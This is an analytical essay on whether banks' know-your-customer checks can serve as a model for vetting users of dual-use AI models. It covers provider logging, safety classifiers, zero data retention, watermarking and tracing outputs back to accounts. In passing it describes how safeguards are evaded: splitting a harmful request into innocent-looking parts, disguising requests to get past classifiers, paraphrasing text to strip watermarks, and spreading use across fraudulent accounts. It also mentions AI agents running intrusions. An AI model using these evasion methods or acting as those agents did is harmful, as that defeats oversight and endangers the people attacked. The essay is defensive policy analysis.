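# Where financial due diligence analogies break down for access to AI capabilities

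## How banks vet customers, and the case for vetting AI users the same way

Customer due diligence is how a bank finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the account for, and keeps that information up to date. Bankers usually call it "know your customer", or KYC. Most countries require it by law to help prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks check low-risk customers briefly and look much harder at those they consider high-risk.

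Since 2023, a number of researchers, some of them at AI companies, have proposed applying this system to AI. They worry about dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both legitimate and harmful work. A model that finds flaws in software can help both engineers repairing them and intruders exploiting them. Information about how viruses escape antibodies helps vaccine researchers and would also help someone building a weapon. A provider (a company that runs such a model and sells or gives access to it) will misjudge many people if it either refuses all such requests or grants them all. The remaining option is to tell users apart, and the comparison with banks comes up often because they have done this for decades.

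### What the rules ask of a bank

The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. It publishes forty Recommendations, which countries write into their own law. The current set, FATF (2012), has been amended many times, most recently in June 2026. Four of the forty cover most of the system described here.

Recommendation 10 lists the checks. When somebody wants to open an account, the bank must identify the customer and verify the identity against reliable, independent documents or data. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, whether directly or through other companies. The bank must understand what the account is for, then keep checking whether transactions fit what it knows about the customer. If it cannot complete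 these checks, it must turn the customer away or close the account, and consider whether to report the failure.

Under Recommendation 11, the bank must keep records of its transactions and checks for at least five years. Under Recommendation 20, it must report promptly if it suspects that money comes from crime or is going to terrorists. It sends this confidential report, called a suspicious activity report in the United States, to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that receives and analyses such reports.

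Recommendation 1 sets out the risk-based approach, under which the effort a bank puts into its checks should match the risk of the customer, the product and the place. Most customers get the standard checks. For a low-risk customer, the bank may simplify them, for example by inferring the account's purpose from its type or updating the file less often. For a high-risk customer, it must do more, which can mean asking where the money came from, getting a senior manager's approval and watching the account more closely.

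In February 2025, FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" in Recommendation 1, defining proportionate measures as those that correspond to the level of risk a bank has identified and effectively reduce it (FATF, 2025). The accompanying amendments matter more than the new wording. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is lower. Before, many banks had applied heavy checks to nearly everyone as a precaution. Supervisors must also take into account what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, so that they do not push it into overcompliance. FATF said it made the changes because about 1.4 billion people still have no bank account.

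FATF has also amended its treatment of customers whom the bank never meets in person. It used to list business with them as an example of potentially higher risk, but now does so only where the bank has taken no suitable measures against that risk. Practically every user of an AI model is remote, so anyone who applies the banking rules to AI should use the amended version, including its lighter treatment of remote customers when suitable measures are in place.

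The rules also give banks more discretion than most outsiders expect. In his explainer *KYC and AML*, Patrick McKenzie, who once worked for the payments company Stripe, points out that US law mostly requires a bank to write down a programme of checks and then follow it. The most specific requirement is to collect each customer's name, residential address, date of birth and an identifying number. Whether a new customer has to visit a branch or show a passport depends on the bank's own policy and on whether its regulator objected. A typical bank has one policy for retail accounts, another for small businesses, and others for commercial clients and private banking. McKenzie notes that these categories tend to match the ones the bank already used for sales.

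### A nurse and a machinery dealer

Two invented customers show what the steps amount to in practice.

A hospital nurse applies for a current account on a phone. The bank asks for the four items above, compares them with a credit bureau's file and checks the name against the sanctions lists. There are no owners to look for. The nurse enters an occupation and selects "salary and household bills" as the purpose of the account, and the bank rates the account low risk. Software compares the payments with those expected of a salaried person and flags nothing for three years. Then a single transfer of $60,000 triggers an alert. An employee sees that the money came from a law firm and writes to ask about it. The nurse sends back a letter about the sale of a late parent's flat, and the employee adds a note to the file and takes no further action. Bank staff have spent perhaps half an hour on this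 customer in three years.

The other applicant is an eight-month-old company that deals in used construction machinery. A holding company in a second country owns it, and two people own the holding company. One of them lives in a country that FATF lists as having weak controls. The bank's policy classifies this applicant as high-risk. An analyst traces the ownership through the holding company to the two people and identifies each of them as though they had applied in their own names. The analyst searches the press for both, asks where the starting capital came from, and requests sample contracts and a forecast of the company's incoming and outgoing payments, with the countries involved and approximate monthly amounts. A senior manager signs off on the account.

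The forecast proves useful in the fifth month, when a textile wholesaler in a country it doesn't mention pays in $180,000. The money leaves the next morning for yet another country. The bank asks for the invoice, which lists two excavators, one with the serial number of a machine the company already sold in the spring. The analyst files a suspicious activity report without telling the customer. The bank may close the account, or keep it open for a while if investigators want to monitor it, and it keeps the records in either case.

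The analyst found a mismatch between how the customer described its business and how its money moved, but nobody at the bank has seen a crime. The bank could find the mismatch only because it had asked about the business beforehand and had a list of payments to compare with the answer.

McKenzie makes a good case that asking customers about an account's purpose can help convict criminals even if it never keeps one out. Any criminal can type "salary and household bills", but lying to a bank can be a serious crime in itself, and the bank keeps the lie on file for years. A prosecutor who would struggle to prove a complicated fraud can often prove a false written statement easily.

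### The proposals to copy the model

An explainer from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two versions of the idea. In one, companies that rent out computing power check the developers who train AI models on it. In the other, AI companies check the people who use their models. Several providers now run verified access programmes, in which they loosen a model's safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, so the explainer's claim that no such scheme exists is out of date.

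The version for computing power came first and is now mostly of historical interest. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of projects. Above the threshold, a cloud company would collect roughly what a bank collects from the machinery dealer: proof of incorporation, a list of directors, a tax number, and the names, birth dates and home addresses of all beneficial owners. Following the US Treasury's definition, an owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The cloud company would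 also ask in general terms what the computing was for, watch for use that did not fit the answer, and report customers with a high-risk profile to the government.

Egan and Heim could copy the banks' approach fairly closely because computing power, like money, can be counted. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they already hold a running total for every customer and can compare it with a threshold without looking at anybody's data. Egan and Heim also expected a form of evasion that banks call structuring, in which a customer breaks a large sum into small ones to stay under a reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a training project across several clouds. They found the purpose of the computing much harder to check, since many cloud companies promise not to look inside their customers' work and some have made it technically impossible.

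However, Egan and Heim covered only the training of models, not the use of finished ones. Someone who asks a finished model twenty questions about a virus would never come near their threshold.

The fullest proposal by an AI company's own researchers for vetting users is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., April 2025), a paper on preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The paper describes banks' duties to vet customers and suggests that developers could vet anyone who wants a model with dual-use capabilities in a similar way. The provider would first decide which uses to allow. It could then ask each applicant for a statement of intended use, much as universities have researchers submit plans for dual-use experiments to a review body. It would ask for government-issued ID and look the applicant up in lists of known terrorists and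 in the press. It would also review the applicant's past queries, as a bank reviews past transactions, to see whether the applicant has a record of safe use or seems likely to attack the safeguards.

Shah and colleagues take almost all their warning signs for monitoring admitted users from banks, including connections from high-risk countries, usage that jumps above the expected volume, and a change in who owns the account. They would penalise users who try to get round the monitoring, and cite as precedent the US law that made structuring a crime. They also describe an arrangement with no counterpart at the nurse's bank, in which the provider offers everybody the full model and checks permission only when a user tries to use a dangerous capability, so most people never encounter the check. These proposals read as a list of options, and Shah and colleagues call access control in AI an emerging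 area with many unexplored possibilities.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026) is the proposal that draws most openly on banking. It covers biological AI tools, the specialised models that design proteins or predict their structure, and proposes three tiers. The tiers are layers of defence that apply to every user, whereas a bank's tiers sort customers by risk.

Tier I is institutional vouching. The organisation that hosts the tool relies on each scientist's university or research institute to vet its own people and take responsibility for having done so. In Tier II the host screens what the tool produces, by comparing new sequences with known ones (a homology search) and by trying to work out what they would do. In Tier III the host monitors users' queries over time for patterns that do not fit the research they declared, much as a bank checks the machinery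 dealer's payments against the forecast.

Feldman and colleagues claim that hosts could start immediately through their terms of service, without any new law. They draw some support from how the United States already controls dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which agents need control and which individuals may not handle them, while each laboratory registers, names a responsible official and decides day to day who gets in. For the riskiest tools, they would add federal vetting of individual researchers, which they admit would be the hardest part to build. They leave review times, appeals and the criteria for a trustworthy institution to whoever implements the scheme. That leaves a lot open, because all of Tier I depends on which institutions qualify.

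Others have proposed the same idea more briefly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of virologists who study pathogens, who could get access to dual-use capabilities after verification. It adds that a provider can revoke access from users who try to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets criteria for legitimate users and also grades the tools by risk. This is closer to FATF's risk-based approach, which considers the product as well as the customer.

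### Asking who wants it

The strongest reason to vet users, and the one Feldman and colleagues start from, is that nobody can reliably recognise a dangerous output in biology, as a host would have to do to prevent weapons work by inspecting outputs. Predicting what a protein will do from its sequence remains too uncertain. Comparing outputs with known threats works for those threats, but design tools are meant to produce new sequences, and a harmful one may resemble no known threat. A host that cannot judge an output can still ask who wants it, what they say it is for and who will answer for them.

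Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, reached much the same conclusion about general chatbots by a different route. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask it, and so might somebody who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies. The wording is the same in both cases, so the text of the question can't distinguish them. A model can try to infer the context from the rest of the conversation, but the user can fabricate that too. A known attack exploits this by breaking a plainly harmful request into a series of innocent-looking ones, each of which the model will answer. Wybitul proposes looking for context that is hard to fabricate, such as an ID check, an institutional affiliation or an official certificate.

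Banks face the same problem in its most extreme form, which largely explains why banking looks like such a good precedent. A $40,000 transfer for coffee and one for cocaine are identical as transfers. Banks could never inspect the content, so they built a system for vetting customers.

The tiers in Wybitul's scheme look much like a bank's. In his illustration for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, require an ID check, which he prices at under two dollars per user. Questions like the one about surface proteins require a biosafety certification. He estimates that if a provider required verification for every query related to pathogens, a far cruder rule than he proposes, it would affect about 0.85 percent of queries. The estimate is rough and comes from published data on how people use one company's models, but it suggests that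 checks limited to dangerous requests would affect very few other users.

Wybitul also argues that verification can be a pure gain for legitimate users. If a provider asks for it only where it would otherwise have refused, users who decline the check lose nothing, and users who accept it get an answer. This seems right for users, but the provider is now giving out answers it used to withhold from everybody. Whether that is safe depends on how many people who would misuse the answers can pass the check. Wybitul assumes, without testing it, that providers can make the requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of them.

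A provider that vets its users must still judge content to some extent. In Wybitul's scheme, a classifier has to detect that an answer belongs to a sensitive category before any check can begin, and Feldman and colleagues keep output screening as their Tier II. But the classifier's task becomes easier, because it only has to detect that a conversation is about virology, without deciding whether that virology is meant for harm.

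Vetting also depends on how much a verified identity reveals about a user. Feldman and colleagues concede that a capable state can set up a front institution to vouch for its people, and that a scientist with a real post and bad intentions would easily pass Tier I. They are reassured about front institutions because financial investigators have learned to detect well-resourced actors behind complicated ownership, but they say careful, slow misuse by insiders remains hard to detect. They expect the scheme to work best against people acting alone, and to make misuse riskier because each user leaves a trail that leads back to a name. The trail is useful even when vetting misjudges someone's intentions, and McKenzie finds the same benefit in the bank's questionnaire.

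### The argument in six premises

The argument that AI companies can vet users because banks vet customers is too vague to assess. Vetting the nurse and the machinery dealer worked because of certain facts about banking, and the case for copying it rests on the mostly unstated assumption that those facts also hold for AI. The facts are listed below.

1. A bank has a structured record of transfers. Each entry gives an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, in a form that software can sort and compare. The alert on the dealer's account came from such entries.

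2. A bank can tie each transfer to a customer. The $180,000 belonged to a known account, and the account to a company with two known owners.

3. A bank deals in money, which the authorities can freeze and trace. A suspicion that comes a week late may still be in time to recover something, or at least to show where it went.

4. A bank can treat the amount as a sign of risk. Nobody wrote to the nurse about the groceries. The letter went out over the $60,000, and in general a bank can spend its attention where the sums are large or out of character.

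5. A bank works among rivals that must follow the same rules. If it turns the dealer away, the bank across the street has to ask for the same documents, so the refusal costs the dealer something.

6. A bank has public institutions behind it. Governments issue the identity documents, keep the company registers and publish the sanctions lists. A financial intelligence unit receives the report, a supervisor checks that the bank is doing its job, and the law punishes the customer who lied.

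The conclusion that providers should control access to dangerous AI capabilities the way banks control access to accounts follows only if each of these conditions also holds for AI or has a substitute. Some of the proposals already include one. Feldman and colleagues would have universities vouch for people who aren't in any public register, and Egan and Heim use chip-hours in place of dollars.

If a premise of the analogy fails and nothing replaces it, only the vetting steps that depend on it fail. If amounts are a poor guide to danger in AI, a provider needs another way to sort its users into tiers, but it can still ask them for identification. If a user whom one provider refuses can get the same help elsewhere, the refusal achieves less, but a record of what that user asked for may still help an investigator.

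## No ledger of transfers: what an AI provider's records show and what they miss

The comparison's first premise is that a bank has a structured record of transfers. An AI provider's record of its customers is often very detailed, but it consists of conversations.

### What travels with a payment

FATF's Recommendation 16 covers payment messages. FATF revised it in June 2025 and expects the changes to take effect by the end of 2030 (FATF, 2025). FATF's non-binding *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, from June 2026, lists the required data field by field.

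A cross-border payment of 1,000 dollars or euros or more must carry the names and account numbers of both sender and recipient. It must also carry the sender's address, the recipient's town and country, and, if the sender is a person, their date of birth. Companies add an official identifier if they have one. The sender's bank has to verify the sender's details, though for an existing customer it can often rely on what it has on file. The banks along the way pass the details on unchanged, and the recipient's bank checks that the money is going to the intended recipient.

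Smaller payments need just names and account numbers, which the bank verifies only if it suspects something. Within one country, the bank can send an account number alone if it can produce the rest of the information within three business days. Card purchases need little more than the card number. If the sender has no account, the bank gives the payment a unique reference number that must lead back to the full customer and transaction records. A reference with only a date and an amount does not count.

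FATF also wants banks to put each item in a dedicated field. It says free text causes more false matches in sanctions screening and forces staff to reconstruct by hand who paid whom.

Records like these form a ledger, which lists transfers of a conserved quantity in standard fields, each with a matching entry at the receiving end. Standard fields let software compare millions of entries. Because money is conserved, the $180,000 that the textile wholesaler paid the machinery dealer must still be somewhere, less fees, and an investigator can ask where. Two separate institutions record each transfer, so if one loses or falsifies its record, the other's remains.

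Real payment systems fall short of this. FATF acknowledges that newer payment companies stand between many customers and their banks, so a bank may no longer see the whole payment chain. And once a customer withdraws cash, the ledger doesn't record where it goes, although the bank still knows how much was withdrawn and when.

### What a provider has instead

OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" on customers who build on its models. These can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). By default, OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. It also holds account details, usage statistics and billing information.

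An AI provider's log has no counterparty. The user who asks a question also gets the answer, so nobody else has a record that could confirm or contradict the provider's. The log also has no useful unit of amount. Providers count tokens, the word fragments they bill for, but a token count measures only length, and a request for a long fantasy novel will use more tokens than almost any dangerous question. Answers also aren't conserved like money, so a user can paste one into ten other places without changing the provider's copy.

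A provider's records are also hard to interpret. FATF complains about stray free text in payment messages, but a provider's log is nearly all free text. It isn't obvious what should count as one entry, because a payment is complete in itself, while a request may be one innocent-looking part of a harmful request that an attacker has split up. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI in which only someone who reads several questions together would suspect a cyberattack.

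### The dealer's money and a backup program

The dealer's $180,000 passed through three banks: the wholesaler's, the dealer's own, and the one abroad that received the money the next morning. For comparison, suppose a user asks a model for a program that finds the newest files in a folder each night, compresses them and sends copies to another computer. The user says it is for office backups. The model writes ninety lines of code, which the user copies. Three weeks later, someone who has broken into a hospital's server by other means runs the program there to steal patient files.

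| | The $180,000 | The backup program |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a record | All three banks | The provider |
| What is in it | Amounts, dates, names, account numbers | An account, a time, a request, ninety lines of code |
| What looks wrong at the time | The payment is missing from the forecast, and the money leaves overnight | Nothing |
| Where the record leads | Each bank's entries name the next account in the chain | Nowhere after the user copies the code |
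| How long it lasts | At least five years | Often 30 days |

An investigator can start at any of the three banks and reach the other two, but one who starts at the hospital has only a program on a server, with nothing connecting it to a provider or a user. If the investigator guesses the right provider and asks within the month, the provider can search its logs for the program's text, which has no equivalent in banking. But changing a few names in the code would defeat an exact search, and a looser search would also return every other user who asked for a backup program that month.

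The provider also had no good reason to refuse, and a better classifier would not have helped. The request was harmless from nearly everyone who might have made it, and what made it harmful happened later, on a computer the provider had no connection to.

A provider's log can record more of the theft if the thief uses an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands itself. The commands and the server's replies pass through the model, so the log can include the name of the hospital's server and the files taken from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions a real operation of this type, documented by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It targeted about 50 organisations. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. In such cases the victim is something like a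 counterparty, and the log can identify it. As people hand whole tasks to agents instead of asking for pieces of text, providers should be able to see more of what their models are used for, if they keep the logs.

### Reading the purpose

So the first premise is false if taken literally. A provider has no entries it can add up, match with somebody else's or follow to the next account. But a defender of the banking comparison can fairly reply that the provider is often better informed than the bank. The dealer's bank saw $180,000 and had to ask for an invoice to find out what it was for. A provider often has the explanation already, because users have to say what they want for the model to help them.

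Users also have some reason to be honest, since a model that has been misled about a task tends to do it worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took two methods of disguising requests to get them past safeguards and tested them on a set of hard science questions. The model's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one method and to 32 percent with the other. Those are substantial losses for someone who needs expert help, but they vary by method, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less. A cover story for ordinary software doesn't reduce performance at all, because the backup program works equally well whatever the user says it is for.

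Providers use software to scan most of this material during the conversation. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers it used with Claude Opus 4, at first only to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic's staff listed prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that could be acceptable but came close to dangerous ones. They had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, and can stop an answer partway through.

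The research version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about one extra refusal in 260. It also added 23 percent to the cost of running the model. It checked prompts and answers separately, but testers found that some harmful answers look innocent without the question.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore had the classifier read the two together. In tests, people trying to break the safeguards found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, roughly half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. Reading everything in context took about 50 percent more computation, so they reduced the load by splitting the work into two checks. The first adds very little computation because it uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on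 to the second, which combines that signal with a separate classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

In a trial alongside the existing safeguards, the finished system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges in Anthropic's real traffic. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that read everything in context. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

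These are good results. The system flags 0.05 percent of all traffic, so false alarms among ordinary users can't exceed that share. The figure doesn't measure how much harmful traffic the system misses, and nobody can measure that directly without already knowing which requests were harmful. (The section on the low cost of misuse discusses what even a low rate of false alarms means when attackers are rare.) The classifiers also cover a fairly narrow subject. Most people never ask about anything close to making a nerve agent, whereas programmers routinely ask for things like the backup program.

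OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a milder response for cybersecurity. When the company's classifiers detected signs of suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, OpenAI sent the traffic to an older model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the system would sometimes catch legitimate work, and affected users could report a mistake or verify their identity to get the stronger model back. This seems a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, because a wrongly flagged programmer gets a somewhat worse assistant for a while, which is easier to put up with than a refusal.

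Providers can also analyze stored traffic later. Anthropic calls this offline monitoring and says it performs better than the real-time classifiers because the analysis can run longer when no user is waiting for an answer. It comes too late to stop a particular exchange, but it lets Anthropic estimate how often the real-time system fails and how often it flags innocent users. It can also detect patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and espionage campaigns that show up only across many requests. Banks similarly compare a payment with an account's history. A provider has to keep the conversations to do this, and they are far more revealing than a list of payments.

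A provider can avoid some of that intrusion if it only wants to know what users in general are doing. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, groups similar conversations and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to a topic as specific as help with a dark comedy, without reading anybody's chat. *Urania* (2025) points out that such systems offered no formal guarantee of privacy, and adds one. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical method which ensures that including or leaving out any single conversation would barely change the published summary. One of its safeguards is to report only keywords that several conversations share.

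Privacy-preserving summaries of conversations can help a provider notice that a new type of request is becoming common, but they are of little use for catching an individual. A stronger privacy guarantee makes them even less useful for that purpose, because nobody can find a lone attacker's conversation in a summary that hardly changes when that conversation is removed.

### When nobody keeps the conversation

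All of this depends on having the text, and the provider doesn't keep it for some of its most important customers. Under zero data retention, the provider deletes prompts and outputs once it has answered the request, apart from a few legal exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company's staff cannot review their content. Classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but separately from the ones before and after. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results under its own zero-retention agreements, so its staff could learn that an account had been flagged eleven times in a week but could not read the exchanges to check whether any of the flags was justified.

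Customers have good reasons for wanting this. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Many of these companies must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. All these proposals are modeled on how banks monitor their customers, and the banks wanted to keep control of their own conversations with an AI system.

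OpenAI's first response was to limit what such customers could get. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, announced a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, for vetted defenders. It warned that access to models like this "may come with limitations", especially under zero data retention. OpenAI expected the problem to be worst on other companies' platforms, where it may see less of who the user is, what system they are working on and why. The wording leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion, but the principle is sound. A provider that cannot see how a customer uses a model has less reason to loosen that model's safeguards, however well it has checked the customer's identity.

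Anthropic went further and, since 9 June 2026, has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers who previously had zero data retention. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when the software flags it, and the system logs each access. Some customers still found this hard to accept, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists a temporary exception for eligible organisations while the company introduces an alternative.

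By the autumn, both companies had arrived at similar alternatives. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. The provider's software reads them there, looks for patterns across sessions, and raises an alert if it finds one. Anthropic's version reached public beta in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, its alerts omit prompts and responses and go to the customer's security team, which can look up the conversations itself. In OpenAI's version, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can decide from this whether to take action against the account, and a customer who disagrees can choose to send the underlying conversation.

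This works well if the culprit is a rogue employee, an outsider with a stolen password or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, since the company wants to know about all of them. It works much less well if the company itself is the culprit, because the detailed warning then goes to the suspect, whereas the dealer's bank reported its suspicion to the authorities without telling the dealer. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, after which its staff may read flagged conversations, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. This may matter little if the customer is a large bank or hospital group, but it would matter a good deal if the customer were a front company. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on how well the provider judges which companies are eligible.

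An AI developer may also not see the conversations of businesses that use its models through a cloud company, as many do. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on its Bedrock platform for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption, and Amazon's own staff may review what the software flags. For most OpenAI models, Amazon stores only the flagged traffic. It does not share the stored conversations with the model's developer in either case.

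If someone did half of a job through Anthropic's own service and half through Amazon Bedrock, each company would hold part of the evidence, and neither could reconstruct the whole job from its own logs. Banks had a similar problem as payment chains grew longer, and FATF responded by requiring them to send the payer's details along with the payment. A cloud company could likewise pass on a warning about a customer without sharing the conversation, but it would have to identify the customer reliably enough for the other company to recognise them.

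## Tying outputs to accounts, and accounts to people

The comparison's second premise is that a bank can tie each transfer to a customer. The equivalent for AI is attribution, in which someone who finds a harmful program or text has to work out which model produced it, then which account was used to request it, and then who is responsible for that account. A bank rarely has to work these out separately, because each payment carries an account number and the bank already knows who owns the account.

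A provider has to establish each link on its own. An investigator with an independent 80 percent chance of establishing each link would establish the whole chain only about half the time.

### From an output to a model

A payment needs no watermark because it exists only as entries in banks' records, but text and code, such as the backup program, work without any record of where they came from.

Providers can try to mark the text itself. A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. In a common type of watermark, the provider uses a secret key to split the possible tokens into two new halves at each step, and makes the model more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the tokens from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of unmarked text it should find about 100, and only about one text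 in 500 would have more than 120. If it finds 140, the text almost certainly came from the marked model.

The same arithmetic explains why short texts are a problem. In a text of 20 tokens, the same proportion is 14 favoured tokens, and at least that many appear by chance in about one text in 17. Predictable text is also hard to mark, because the provider can't nudge the model towards another word where only one fits. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, reviewed the methods from the point of view of companies that might use them, and found that token-by-token methods often weaken substantially on short or predictable text.

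The marks work well on longer text that nobody has edited. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a test of three models, each with its own mark, in which each detector flagged 91 to 92 percent of its own model's outputs and around 1 percent of the others'. However, people usually edit AI text, as *SAMark* (2026) points out, and ordinary edits weaken a mark that depends on individual words. After another model paraphrased the text once, the *OpenMarkX* detector caught only 32 percent of it at a 1 percent false alarm rate. After three rounds, it caught 17 percent. Some newer methods mark the meaning of whole sentences, so the mark survives rewording better, but they take more computation.

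Code is even harder to mark than prose because changing a single token can break a program, whereas words can usually be swapped. This leaves less room for a mark, as *RoCoMark* (November 2026) explains. Rewriting the code also removes most marks. In a test described in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), several models rewrote 250 marked programs without changing what they did. The mark survived most often with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model, but still in only 32.8 percent of cases. It survived there mainly because the model had left some variable names unchanged. The paper treats this as a limit on all marks that a provider adds to the surface of finished code. *RoCoMark* is an attempt to make sturdier marks.

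Even a good detector can mislead people searching for marked text if very little text is marked. In an example from Phan and colleagues, one document in a thousand carries the mark, and the detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. In a million documents, it would flag about 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so fewer than half its flags would be right. False flags are less of a problem for an investigator who has a single program from a hacked server and other reasons to think a model wrote it.

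The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, but largely exempts the outputs that matter here. Since 2 December 2026, the requirement has applied to older systems as well as new ones. The European Commission's guidelines on the law (2026) exclude source code, scripts, configuration files and an AI agent's web requests. The accompanying voluntary code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). For other media, the code relies partly on signed metadata, a tamper-evident note of origin attached to the file, which plain text can't carry.

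These exemptions fit the law's purpose, which is to keep people from mistaking machine-made content for human work. A backup program doesn't deceive anyone in that way, so the thief's program on the hospital server would have carried no mark. The Commission writes that the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. Even if the program had carried a mark, the investigator would have learned from it only which provider to ask.

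A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls how it picks tokens and can leave out this type of watermark. Victims may therefore have excellent records of an attack and still be unable to tie it to an account. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know which model had carried them out, or whether that model was open-weight or ran on a provider's servers.

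### From a model to an account

If the investigator does know the provider, the provider can search its logs for the output, as with the backup program. The search fails if the customer had zero data retention or changed the text too much.

A watermark could in principle help here too. Phan and colleagues discuss marks that identify a particular user or session, which a provider could read without keeping the conversation. But false matches multiply with the number of identifiers. If a provider gave each of ten million accounts its own key, and each key wrongly matched one text in a million, an innocent text would match about ten accounts. An investigator could use such a result to narrow a list of suspects, but it would hardly be enough to accuse anyone.

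A user can also split one project across several accounts or providers, so that no single account or provider has a record of the whole. When a customer splits a large sum of money into smaller transactions, known as structuring, a bank can reconnect them more easily because it can add up the amounts, while the parts of a technical project may not resemble each other.

Providers can still piece together some projects if the projects are big enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company attributes them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it believes wanted Claude's answers to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek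 for 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

A single request could look ordinary, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic now uses software to look for coordinated accounts and shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

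The developers were conspicuous because they needed an enormous number of answers, on average nearly 700 per account. Somebody who wanted forty answers and split them among four accounts would leave no such pattern. The second link is therefore much more reliable for bulk copying than for the misuse that most worries proponents of vetting.

### From an account to a person

The fraudulent accounts did not show who was behind them. Anthropic says it identified the users from other evidence, including IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans. This is one company's account of its competitors, and it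 describes the evidence without publishing it. If it is right, a provider can sometimes identify users who lied about who they were, but Anthropic had millions of exchanges to work with.

Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and schemes for startups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. All three offer special terms to people with a certain status. Verified access programmes do the same, and the access they grant is worth more to an attacker than a discount, so their operators should expect determined fraud.

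Even an honest identity check establishes only who opened the account, not who is using it. A thief may have the password, or a whole laboratory may share one login. Banks have this problem too, but their customers have a reason to guard their logins, since a thief could empty the account, whereas someone who lends a colleague an AI account loses very little. (The section on which elements of tiered due diligence survive covers hardware keys and other login rules.)

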